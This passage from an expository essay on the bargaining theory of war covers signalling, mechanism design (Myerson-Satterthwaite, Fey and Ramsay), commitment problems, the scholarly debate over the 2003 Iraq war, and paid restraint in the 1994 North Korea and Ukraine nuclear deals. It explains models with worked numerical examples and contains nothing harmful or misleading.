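If leaders fear punishment for bluffing, they will avoid bluffs they might have to abandon, so the record will contain few punishments. This would explain the missing cases, but not the vagueness of leaders' threats. A leader who wanted to be believed could have committed himself with a clear threat, but most leaders preferred to keep a way out. Tomz's result may therefore be correct about voters and still matter little in crises, because leaders rarely create the situation he described to his respondents.

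### When words alone inform

Talk is useless in Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it game because every type wants the smallest possible demand, but interests are not always completely opposed. Most work on the subject starts from a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an informed sender makes a free statement and a receiver then acts on it. Communication can be more precise the more closely the two parties' interests agree, as Trager summarises it in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. Marco Battaglini later showed that the receiver may be able to learn everything when several issues are at stake and it can consult more than one sender.

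Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) argues that states have a reason to be honest because they want to be believed in later disputes. Suppose a bluff has a 60 per cent chance of success and wins 10 when it works. If the opponent calls the bluff, nobody believes the state's threats for some time, and it loses 20 in other disputes. The bluff is then worth minus 2 on average (six tenths of 10, less four tenths of 20). A state in this position will admit when an issue matters little to it, so that others believe it when one matters a great deal. This reasoning requires enough future disputes in which a reputation for honesty is useful. If a single prize is very large, or a government does not expect to last, the later losses matter less and bluffing becomes worthwhile.

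Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) looks instead at the immediate reaction to a threat. The threatened state can arm, strike first or look for allies, and any of these leaves the state that made the threat worse off. A state with only a mild interest in the issue will therefore keep quiet to avoid provoking the other side, so a private threat can be convincing even though making it carries no direct penalty. Bethmann's caution towards Britain in July 1914 fits this pattern.

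Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* explains that the size of a demand can also be informative. Suppose an opponent will readily give up half of a disputed province, but if asked for all of it has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing and otherwise concedes nothing. For a state that values the two halves equally, asking for everything is worth 40 per cent of the province on average and asking for half is worth 50, so it asks for half. If one half is nearly useless to the state without the port in the other, a compromise might be worth only 20 per cent of the whole, and the state will ask for everything. The large demand is believable because it puts a compromise at risk. The state can still decide whether to fight if the opponent refuses, so the demand does not create the risk of accidental war that mobilising an army does in Fearon's account.

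All of these mechanisms concern resolve. They are less helpful to a state that wants to prove how well its army would perform, because that doubt is about its capabilities rather than its preferences.

### Learning by fighting

War provides evidence about an enemy's strength. Suppose a government thinks its enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong enemy would win seven battles in ten and a weak one four in ten. After one defeat, the government should raise the probability that its enemy is strong from 50 to 64 per cent. After two defeats the probability is 75 per cent, and after three it is 84 per cent. At some point the government will accept terms it had rejected before the war.

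Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) distinguishes what the parties learn from battle from what they learn at the negotiating table. A weak government can refuse an offer to look strong, but it cannot choose to win a battle. In Slantchev's model, the two sides learn from both sources and settle once their expectations are close enough. The gap between their expectations therefore explains both why fighting starts and why it ends. This formalizes Blainey's observation that wars end when the two sides come to agree about their relative power.

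Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) also replaces the single, decisive war of Fearon's model with a series of rounds. Any round may destroy one side's ability to continue, or may leave both able to fight and talk again. A state that is unsure of its opponent's costs or strength starts with a low offer and raises it as the opponent holds out. Opponents with the most to lose from fighting accept early, and the others fight on for better terms. The state learns about its opponent's costs only from refused offers, but it can also learn about its opponent's strength from the battles.

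Fighting therefore reveals information that talk cannot, but only by inflicting the losses that a settlement was supposed to avoid. Changing how the two sides negotiate would be a less destructive solution.

### A buyer and a seller with hidden values

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied about the simplest bargain in which both sides have secrets. A seller owns one object and a buyer wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to himself, but knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

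- The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Neither party can gain by misstating his value if the other is honest.
- Each party, knowing his own value, expects to do at least as well as he would by staying away.
- No outsider has to add money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all four conditions if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, meaning that some possible buyers value the object less than some possible sellers do, and others value it more.

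Economists use the *revelation principle* to prove results about every possible bargaining procedure without examining each one. Suppose both parties to a game of offers and counter-offers are playing as well as they can. Each could instead confide his value to an intermediary, who would then play the game on their behalf exactly as they would have played it. If a party could gain by lying to the intermediary, he could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which contradicts the assumption that he was already playing as well as he could. Every outcome of such a game is therefore also the outcome of some procedure in which both parties report honestly, so economists need to examine only those procedures.

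Getting both parties to report their values honestly costs more than the sale yields. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To remove the buyer's reason to understate his value, the price he pays must not depend on what he reports. He can pay the lowest value that would still have won him the object, which is the seller's value. By the same logic, the seller has to receive the buyer's value. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each party gains 0.5, which is the whole gain from the sale, so someone else has to supply the missing 0.5.

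An *information rent* is the extra payment a party obtains because the other side does not know how little it would have accepted. In this example, the two sides' rents add up to twice the expected gain from trade, which is 1/6, so the outsider has to contribute another 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure that completes every worthwhile sale needs a smaller subsidy.

Without a subsidy some worthwhile sales have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that, whatever the rules, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average in the sales that go through. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gap would be only 1/3. The least damaging way to raise it is to give up the sales with the smallest gaps. If a sale requires a gap of at least g, the average gap among completed sales is

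g + (1 − g)/3,

and this reaches 1/2 when g is 1/4. The best possible procedure therefore completes a sale only when the object is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. That happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain is 1/2, which gives 9/64. The possible gains are 1/6, so the procedure captures 27/32 of them, or about 84 per cent.

An ordinary form of bargaining achieves this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had analysed a game in which both parties name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium both shade their prices. The seller asks for two thirds of his value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12. A seller at 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them 0.2 between them.

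The table compares this game with some other procedures for the same buyer and seller.

| Procedure | When a sale takes place | Worthwhile sales completed | Possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name a price and split the difference | Buyer's value is higher by at least 0.25 | 56% | 84% |
| Buyer makes a single offer | Buyer's value is at least twice the seller's | 50% | 75% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | Seller's value is below 0.5 and buyer's is above it | 50% | 75% |
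| Broker sets the terms to maximise its own profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 0.5 | 25% | 50% |

Even the best procedure loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but only 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the lost sales are mostly those with the least to gain. A fixed price is crude but does fairly well. In *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, McAfee (2007) proved that it loses at most half of the possible gains as long as the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

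When the buyer's whole range of values lies above the seller's, the problem disappears. If the seller's value is between 40 and 90 and the buyer's is between 100 and 150, a fixed price of 95 is acceptable to every possible pair. Neither side can move the price by lying, so neither has a reason to lie. In the earlier example of paid restraint, a price of 110 set by someone else would have produced a deal every time, because it is below the payer's value of 120 and above the higher of the state's two possible values, 100. If the state's possible values had run above 120 and the payer's value had also been hidden, no procedure could have secured every worthwhile deal.

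The theorem assumes that every value within each range is possible. Without this assumption, the result can fail. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale even though the ranges overlap. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much they already have. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

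### Applying the method to war

By the 2000s there were many models of war, and small changes in the order of moves could reverse their conclusions. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay used the revelation principle to find results that hold for any negotiating procedure, including direct talks, mediation and arbitration.

Fey and Ramsay changed the trading model to fit relations between states. Unlike a buyer and seller, states cannot sign an enforceable contract before they know its exact terms. Their model therefore lets either side reject a settlement after seeing it and go to war instead, a condition they call *voluntary agreements*. Each side can also learn from the settlement on offer, since good terms may reveal that the opponent is weak. War is always costly in their model, so both sides know from the start that some settlement would be better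 for both than fighting. In the trading model, such shared knowledge makes a fixed price work, so one might expect it to prevent war too.

An arbitrator can prevent war when the only secret is what war would cost each side. Suppose both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6. The arbitrator can propose that A take 0.6 of the prize and B 0.4, a split that does not depend on either side's costs. Both accept, however resolved they are, because fighting would give them the same shares on average, minus the costs of war.

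If a procedure always avoids war and costs may be as low as zero, every type of a state must expect the same settlement, equal to its chance of winning. If one type did better, the others would imitate it, because no risk of war would deter them. States can gain from greater resolve only under procedures that carry some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay also prove that when costs are hidden, a state with lower costs expects to do at least as well as one with higher costs and runs at least as great a risk of war. This holds under every procedure, whether or not agreements are voluntary.

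A state may refuse arbitration even when arbitration could prevent a war. In the earlier example of Fearon's game, A's best demand risked war but brought A 0.556 on average. An arbitrator who split the prize evenly would remove that risk but leave A with only 0.5, so A will prefer to make the demand if it can.

Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own type. Equally matched sides have even chances in a war, and a strong side beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. A strong side therefore puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent, the average of 50 and 80. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, a strong side will not settle for less than 0.55 of it. A weak side can claim to be strong, and in a procedure that always avoids war nothing exposes the claim, so every type on both sides has to get at least 0.55, which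 is impossible because the two shares would add up to more than the prize.

Under Fey and Ramsay's general condition, some procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if and only if the combined costs of war at least equal the optimism of the strongest types. To measure that optimism, they add the chances of winning that the strongest type on each side expects before negotiations start and subtract 1, which gives 0.3 in the example. The same test applied to two mutually optimistic states in Fearon's model, except that the weak types now also get the terms needed to satisfy the strong ones.

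Even when costs are somewhat above the threshold, the choice of procedure can determine whether there is a risk of war. In a model by William Reed (2003), country 1 makes a single offer and only country 2 knows country 1's chance of winning. If that chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, some procedure guarantees peace once the countries' combined costs of war reach 0.2, but the single offer avoids all risk of war only when they reach 0.4.

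A third party can also pay to make up the shortfall. In the example with strong and weak types, combined costs are 0.2 but 0.3 is required, so the third party would have to add 0.1. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might pay, but the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize when the costs of war are low.

Their examples of the two kinds of uncertainty are Britain in the 1930s and the Arab-Israeli War of 1973. Britain knew a good deal about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973 nobody doubted that Israel would defend itself, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

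In a companion paper of 2009, Fey and Ramsay allowed settlements that waste part of the prize, and the main conclusions still held. They also hold if war consists of many rounds with talks in between, as in Powell's model. But the test is strict, because a procedure fails if it leaves any chance of war. The theorem does not establish how large the remaining risk would be under the best procedure, and it might be small.

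### The dispute over mutual optimism

Even if hidden strength makes war unavoidable under some conditions, it does not follow that mutual optimism causes wars between rational states. Fey and Ramsay had denied that it does in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Their argument uses a different assumption about how wars start, that both sides must choose to fight and will settle if either prefers to.

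The strong and weak types from the last example illustrate the argument. Suppose the alternative to war is an even split. A strong side expects to win 65 per cent of the time, so after costs of 0.1 fighting looks worth 0.55, which beats 0.5. But war happens only if both sides choose it, and a weak opponent would not, so any opponent the strong side fights is also strong. Its chance of winning is then 50 per cent, which makes fighting worth only 0.4 after costs, so it should take the even split.

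The reasoning is general. Across all the situations in which both sides choose war, their true chances of winning add up to 1. War is costly, so together they get less than the whole prize, and at least one of them would have been better off settling. This is close to Aumann's point about agreeing to disagree. By the time both sides go to war, each has learned what it needed to know from the other's willingness to fight.

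Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that the result comes from giving each side the power to impose peace on the other. In their model, the states bargain over the terms of a settlement, and a state that rejects the terms can start a war by itself. Optimism on both sides can then lead two rational states to war.

The numerical example supports them if only that assumption is changed. A strong side that can attack alone does not have to wait for its opponent's consent, so it learns nothing from whether the opponent would consent. Its opponent may be strong or weak, and fighting is worth 0.55 to it on average, so it will refuse an even split.

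By 2011 Fey and Ramsay had adopted the same assumption for their own theorem and described the new results as the complement of the mutual optimism argument. The remaining dispute is largely about what to call the cause. Slantchev and Tarar blame the two sides' inflated expectations. Fey and Ramsay stress the incentive to misrepresent, because two strong sides that could prove their strength would see that their chances were even and would settle.

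The rule that either side can start a war fits Pearl Harbor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq better than a rule requiring both to agree, although a country under attack can still give in without much of a fight, as Denmark did in 1940. The rule also fits a purchase of restraint, because the payer and the forgoing state must both accept a deal, and either can bring about the outside option by walking away.

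## Hidden information or promises that cannot be kept: the debate over Iraq

Bargaining can also fail between two states that know everything about each other, because nobody can make a state keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Fearon used this commitment problem to explain preventive wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) made it the main rival to private information as an explanation of war.

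Powell accepted that states hide information and that this matters, but he argued that models of hidden information fit some wars badly, such as long civil wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon, who studied these wars, observed that after a few years both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve. If hidden information had kept them fighting, they should have settled by then.

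Powell's other example is the Second World War. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would concede it rather than fight, however large the concession. But as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, it became less willing to settle. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to satisfy Hitler if Germany was really after territory in the East.

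Hitler was uncertain about Britain too. On 25 August 1939 he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then called it off within hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. When he attacked a week later, he still expected Britain to stay out. Powell thinks this uncertainty affected the timing of the war. But in the summer of 1940 Hitler attacked Britain because it was standing firm, so better information might only have postponed the fighting. Powell acknowledges that this is a judgment about something that did not happen.

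### When power shifts too fast

Suppose a declining state and a rising state have an income of 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. Either can start a war in either year. The winner takes all the income from then on, but fighting destroys a tenth of it. The declining state would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but a war next year with probability only 0.2. Both states know all of this.

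A war this year would bring the declining state 144 on average (0.8 of 180) and the rising state 36. Peace preserves the full 200, so both would prefer a split of 150 and 50. To give the declining state 150, the rising state would have to hand over all of this year's 100 and another 50 next year. But by next year the rising state could get 72 by fighting (0.8 of 90), so it will leave its rival no more than 28. The declining state can therefore count on at most 128 from peace, less than the 144 it expects from war, so it attacks.

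A slower shift would make a deal possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rising state could get 54 by fighting next year and would be willing to leave the declining state 46. The declining state could then count on up to 146 from peace, slightly better than war.

Powell's condition compares the shift in power with the gains from peace. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states can each secure by force now, and M₁′ what the rising state will be able to secure in the next period. B is the total value of what they have to divide from now on, and δ is the weight they give to the next period's payoffs compared with this one's. Bargaining fails if

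δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the rising state's gain in power, and the right side is the *bargaining surplus*, the amount that peace saves. In the example, δ is 1, the rising state's power grows from 36 to 72, and peace saves 20. The gain of 36 is more than 20, so no deal holds. With the slower shift, the gain is only 18, so a deal is possible.

The shift could come from economic growth, a new weapon or rapid progress in AI. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains why first-strike advantages are dangerous: a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which shifts power to the opponent. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, no division is safe once a state's chance of winning is about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its opponent does. Conceding land with military value, such as the Golan Heights, can also shift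 power by itself.

Powell adds a separate mechanism, in which states fight because peace is too expensive. If two states must spend heavily on arms every year to deter each other, one of them may prefer a war that could end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinitely maintaining a lead over the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

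Gartzke had already raised two objections to commitment problems in *War Is in the Error Term*. One is that somebody could pay the vulnerable side in advance, in a form that is hard to take back, such as technical assistance or aid that it consumes. In the example, the rising state cannot pay enough in advance because it has only 100 to give this year. An outsider could lend the rising state the rest, but would have to trust it to repay.

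The other objection is that a commitment problem explains why a war starts but not why it stops. If no one believes a state's promise of restraint before the war, it is unclear why anyone should believe it afterwards. Gartzke concluded that such wars should continue until one side is physically unable to fight, which would make them rare and very destructive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also found that no existing version of the theory met Blainey's requirement that the causes of war should help to explain its end. The objection is weaker for a war in which the attacker sets out to remove the government it does not trust, as the United States did in Iraq.

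### What Iraq had and what others believed

The United States led the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 after accusing Saddam Hussein of developing weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons. The Iraq Survey Group investigated after the invasion, and its 2004 Duelfer report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The report also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once international sanctions ended.

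Saddam could have done more to remove the doubt. In September 2002 he agreed to readmit United Nations inspectors after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. He refused to acknowledge that he had dismantled the nuclear programme. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) cites the Survey Group's conclusion that he wanted Iran, Israel and audiences at home to remain unsure.

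Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. Woods, Lacey and Williamson reported in 2006 that he "flatly rejected a suggestion that the regime remove all doubts", because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. In Fearon's account, an honest state struggles to prove what it says, whereas Saddam did not want to prove that Iraq lacked the weapons.

### Deterrence by doubt

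If armed states can easily prove that they are armed, and gain by doing so, others will assume that a state that stays silent is unarmed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) explains how a state can still leave others unsure whether it is armed.

In their model, a small state may try to build advanced weapons, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power cannot see whether the small state has tried or succeeded. Inspectors could find out easily and without error, but the small state can turn them away. The small state does not know whether the big power is a hawk, which would attack whether or not the small state is armed, a dove, which would never attack, or an opportunist, which would attack only if the small state is unarmed.

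Suppose the small state assigns a probability of 0.4 to a dove, 0.5 to an opportunist and 0.1 to a hawk. An attack reduces the small state's payoff by 100 if it is unarmed and by 60 if it is armed. A weapons programme reduces its payoff by 4 and has an even chance of success.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed state faces a 60 per cent risk of attack and loses 60 on average. Only hawks would attack an armed state, so it loses 6 on average. The small state therefore tries to arm, because an even chance of avoiding 54 in losses is worth 27, far more than the 4 it gives up by trying.

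Without inspections, weapons cannot deter anyone, because the big power does not know whether they exist. All they do is reduce the damage from an attack by 40. Trying to arm gives the small state an even chance of having weapons, which is worth 4 only if the risk of attack is at least 20 per cent. In equilibrium the risk is exactly 20 per cent, because hawks attack and opportunists do so one time in five. The small state is therefore indifferent about arming and tries to arm half the time, so it has weapons with probability 0.25.

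A one in four chance that the small state has weapons is just enough to restrain an opportunist that gains 10 from attacking an unarmed state and loses 30 from attacking an armed one, because at those odds it is indifferent between attacking and holding back. Ambiguity halves the chance that the small state has weapons, from 50 to 25 per cent, and cuts its average losses, including spending on the programme, from 37 to 20.

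An unarmed state keeps quiet because opportunists would attack if they knew the truth. To explain why an armed state also keeps quiet, Baliga and Sjöström add a small probability that its leader is "crazy", meaning that he might share the weapons with terrorists. Such a leader values the weapons more in peacetime than others do, so he has more to gain from revealing them to prevent an attack. A big power that saw the weapons would suspect that it was dealing with him, and even an opportunist would then attack. (The numerical example ignores this type because it is so rare.)

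Big powers can gain from ambiguity too. If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power prefers it, because the small state arms much less often. If weapons are cheap, some opportunists would rather know whether an attack is safe. Baliga and Sjöström find that a big power's words can then be informative, even though they carry no direct penalty. Some opportunists demand inspections and accept a greater risk that the small state will arm. Hawks and doves don't need the inspectors' findings, so they speak gently to discourage the small state from arming.

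The model explains how an unarmed ruler might gain from doubt about whether he is armed, but it fits Iraq's neighbours better than it fits the United States in 2003. An opportunist attacks because it thinks its target is weak, whereas American leaders said they were attacking because Iraq might become too dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed state alone but attack an armed one that might be crazy. An unarmed state facing a tough dove would be safer if it could prove that it had no weapons.

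*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two adversaries, one that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack if it were building up its strength. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Saddam may have faced both kinds of adversary. If Iran was the first and the United States the second, any proof that reassured Washington might have encouraged Tehran to attack.

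### Self-deception or a hidden shift in power

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, used the Iraq war to argue that rationalist theory is incomplete. He accepted that Iraq's inability to credibly promise not to develop weapons of mass destruction or share the technology was a fundamental cause of the war. But he did not consider private information an important obstacle to agreement, because both governments had deluded themselves. Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programme, and Saddam did not properly assess American resolve. Lake argued that the theory also left out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war. He called for a new behavioural theory of war that would account for biases like those of the two governments.

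Debs and Monteiro replied with a fully rationalist explanation in "Known Unknowns" (2014). In Powell's account of preventive war, power shifts for reasons outside the model. Debs and Monteiro instead treat the shift as the result of a state's decision to invest, which takes time to produce results. The other state can attack in the meantime, but it may not know whether the investment is under way.

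Suppose an Iraqi bomb would do 100 units of damage to the American position and a preventive war would do 20. If the United States could see any weapons programme as it began, it could credibly threaten to attack, and Iraq would have no reason to pay for a programme it could not finish. Debs and Monteiro find that peace then holds however large the potential shift in power. If a programme can stay hidden, the United States has to act on suspicion, and war does less expected damage than waiting once it thinks the chance of a hidden programme exceeds one in five.

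The attacks of 11 September 2001 made US leaders more afraid that Iraq might pass a bomb to terrorists and less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. If the feared damage rises from 100 to 400, a suspicion of one in twenty is enough to justify war. North Korea had a real nuclear programme, but its conventional forces could inflict heavy losses on the United States and its allies. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, because the United States already had few military options there. If the harm from war would be 150 and the harm from the bomb 100, even certainty about the programme would not justify an attack.

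This explanation needs both theories. If Iraq could have bound itself never to build a bomb, the United States would not have needed to know what Iraq was doing. If the United States could have detected any attempt in time, its threat to attack would have been enough to deter Iraq. Lake responded on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Debs and Monteiro had turned a problem of credible commitment into one of asymmetric information. He thought this was a useful addition to the theory but not an accurate account of what happened.

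Lake questioned whether there was any uncertainty in 2002 and 2003, when everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons. They were wrong, but they acted as if they knew. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials were not certain that Saddam was arming but could not rule it out, and that they set an exceptionally high standard for proof that he was not.

They also disagreed about why Saddam did not make clear that he had no weapons of mass destruction once war looked almost certain. Lake stressed Saddam's need to deter Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Debs and Monteiro replied that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so this could not have been the fundamental cause of the war. Lake had similarly criticized rationalist theory, arguing that problems of information and commitment are always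 present and so cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea. Neither criticism is decisive, because a constant condition can contribute to a war even if something else triggers it, such as the September 11 attacks.

The cost of the occupation is the most awkward fact for Debs and Monteiro, whose explanation depends on American leaders expecting the war to cost little. The model can explain why leaders with that expectation chose to fight, but not why they had it. Lake argues that the administration defined success as removing Saddam and failed to consider the anarchy that might follow. He suspects this was deliberate, because realistic estimates would have reduced public support. A writer for Washington Monthly also asked how Debs and Monteiro could consider a strike on Iran's nuclear sites too costly if invading and occupying Iraq was not. In the example, raising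 the cost of war from 20 to 150 would have made the invasion a mistake even if Iraq had been building a bomb.

Lake still studies war as a bargaining problem. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) write that the view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced an older view in which states seek victory. Lake's criticism is about how much of the Iraq war the theory can explain without psychology and domestic politics.

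### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most useful American records would be those from the months when inspectors were back in Iraq. If uncertainty drove the decision, inspections that found nothing should have made officials think a hidden programme was less likely, even if some suspicion remained. If officials had already made up their minds, the findings would not have changed their views, or might even have been taken as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. Lake says the intention to fight was clear by the autumn of 2002, before the inspectors returned. This supports his reading, but a government may also prepare for war to make an opponent back down.

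Records of the planning for the occupation would also help. Low estimates that planners reached honestly would fit Debs and Monteiro's explanation. If leaders suppressed higher estimates to win public support, the explanation would have to include domestic politics. Those leaders could still have been rational, since Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning it would improve the faction's chances of staying in office.

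Debs and Monteiro say Saddam hoped that Russia or France would prevent an invasion, or that casualties would turn the American public against it. If he had reasonable grounds for these hopes, he may have taken a rational risk and lost, but Lake's explanation is stronger if he ignored good evidence against them.

Which explanation is right also depends on what would have satisfied the United States. Hidden information was essential to the war if full disclosure would have prevented it. But American leaders might still have feared that Iraq would rearm once sanctions and inspections ended, in which case even perfect proof of its current disarmament would not have been enough. The Duelfer report's finding about Saddam's intentions makes that fear reasonable, although it does not show that Iraq could have rearmed quickly.

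Debs and Monteiro mention another test, whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq as president, but nobody can carry it out and scholars disagree about the answer. Powell warns that the two theories will generally be hard to separate, because models with private information can fit almost any behaviour. Researchers may have to judge which mechanism explains a set of cases more convincingly.

### Why individual wars are unpredictable

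Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* limits what any single case can prove. A government considers everything it knows about its opponent when it decides what to demand, so if war breaks out because the demand was too high, the cause is something the government did not know. An observer with the same information could not have predicted the war either. Gartzke compares this to financial markets, where prices already reflect what investors know and only surprises move them.

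Gartzke illustrates the argument with Fearon's $100 example, again with even odds and a cost to A of $20. B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $50. He has A demand $75, the largest demand that an opponent with average costs would accept, and concludes that war is as likely as peace.

But A's best demand is $65, not $75. Demanding $75 would bring A $75 half the time and a war worth $30 the other half, an average of $52.50. Demanding $65 would succeed 70 per cent of the time and bring A an average of $54.50, with a 30 per cent risk of war. If B's cost could be no higher than $30, A's best demand would be $55 and the risk would fall to about 17 per cent. Gartzke's claim that states in this position should fight about half the time is therefore wrong for his own example.

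His main point still holds after the correction, because an observer can calculate the risk of war but cannot tell whether this particular B will fight. Researchers can therefore test the theory by comparing how often different groups of states go to war. States with no serious dispute, or no means of attacking each other, should rarely fight. Among those that might fight, war should be less common where they know more about each other or have better ways of signalling their resolve.

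Such tests need large samples, including disputes that ended peacefully. Gartzke argues that even a series of contrary cases cannot refute a rationalist theory of war, because under such a theory some states will stay at peace in the same conditions in which others fight. Case studies also risk circular reasoning. A historian who knows that a state fought may conclude that it was resolute, then use that resolve to explain the war.

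The Duelfer report contained information that American leaders did not have in 2003. It proved them wrong about Iraq's weapons, but it cannot by itself establish whether their suspicion was reasonable at the time. Debs and Monteiro claim only that preventive war becomes more likely when weapons programmes are harder to detect, or when the losses from war would be small compared with the shift in power it would prevent. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare many suspected programmes, including those that ended in negotiated deals. They would need to use estimates that governments made, before they knew the outcome, of how easily they could detect each programme and how much they would lose in a war.

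## The record of paying for restraint: weapons, forests and industrial gases

States have paid other states to give up nuclear weapons, and companies have paid landowners and factories to keep greenhouse gases out of the atmosphere. In both cases, the payer buys the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the payment. Climate economists call the expected outcome without payment the *baseline*. If a landowner would have cleared 100 hectares of forest and clears only 20, the payment has saved 80 hectares. If he convinces the payer that he would have cleared 300, the payer pays for 280. The payer can check by satellite that he cleared 20 hectares, but only the landowner knows how many he had meant to clear.

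The nuclear bargains resemble paid restraint in frontier AI more closely than carbon markets do, because the parties are states and the technology is dangerous. But researchers have measured exaggeration in carbon markets, while nobody can say how much the states in the nuclear bargains exaggerated.

### North Korea, 1994

In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from making nuclear weapons, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not start work there until 1992. By then the country had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for separating plutonium from its spent fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. It told the inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Their samples suggested that it had done so several times, and US intelligence thought it might have enough plutonium for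 one or two bombs.

In the spring of 1994, with the dispute unresolved, North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several more bombs. Moving the fuel also destroyed evidence that the inspectors needed to work out how much plutonium the country had already made.

The United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* in Geneva. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and the separation plant. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. In a separate letter, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), the president promised to use the full powers of his office to "facilitate arrangements" for financing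 and building the reactors, but he did not guarantee their delivery.

*The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that North Korea would first freeze its programme, then "eventually" allow inspections to account for all of its nuclear material, and only then dismantle its reactors. The United States therefore started paying for a freeze at the sites it could see without knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, and left that dispute for later.

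Neither side got all it expected. Oil deliveries often came late, and the consortium poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. Two months later, US officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which can produce bomb material without a reactor. The oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the Yongbyon reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. How far the enrichment work had advanced by 2002 is still in dispute.

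The deal stopped the reactor from making new plutonium for eight years. But it covered only the programme that outsiders knew about, and North Korea could collect the payment while it worked on another.

### Ukraine, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. Outsiders knew these numbers fairly well, but they didn't know whether Ukraine could ever use the weapons or how much it wanted to keep them.

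Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making bomb material or replacing old warheads. But Ukraine had built missiles for the Soviet Union and had many skilled engineers, and experts disagreed about how long it would need to take control of the weapons. Its intentions were unclear too. Its parliament declared in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons, but in 1993 it claimed ownership of the warheads. The claim improved Ukraine's bargaining position, but many deputies sincerely feared Russia, so a foreign government could not easily tell whether the claim was a negotiating tactic or reflected a real wish to keep the weapons.

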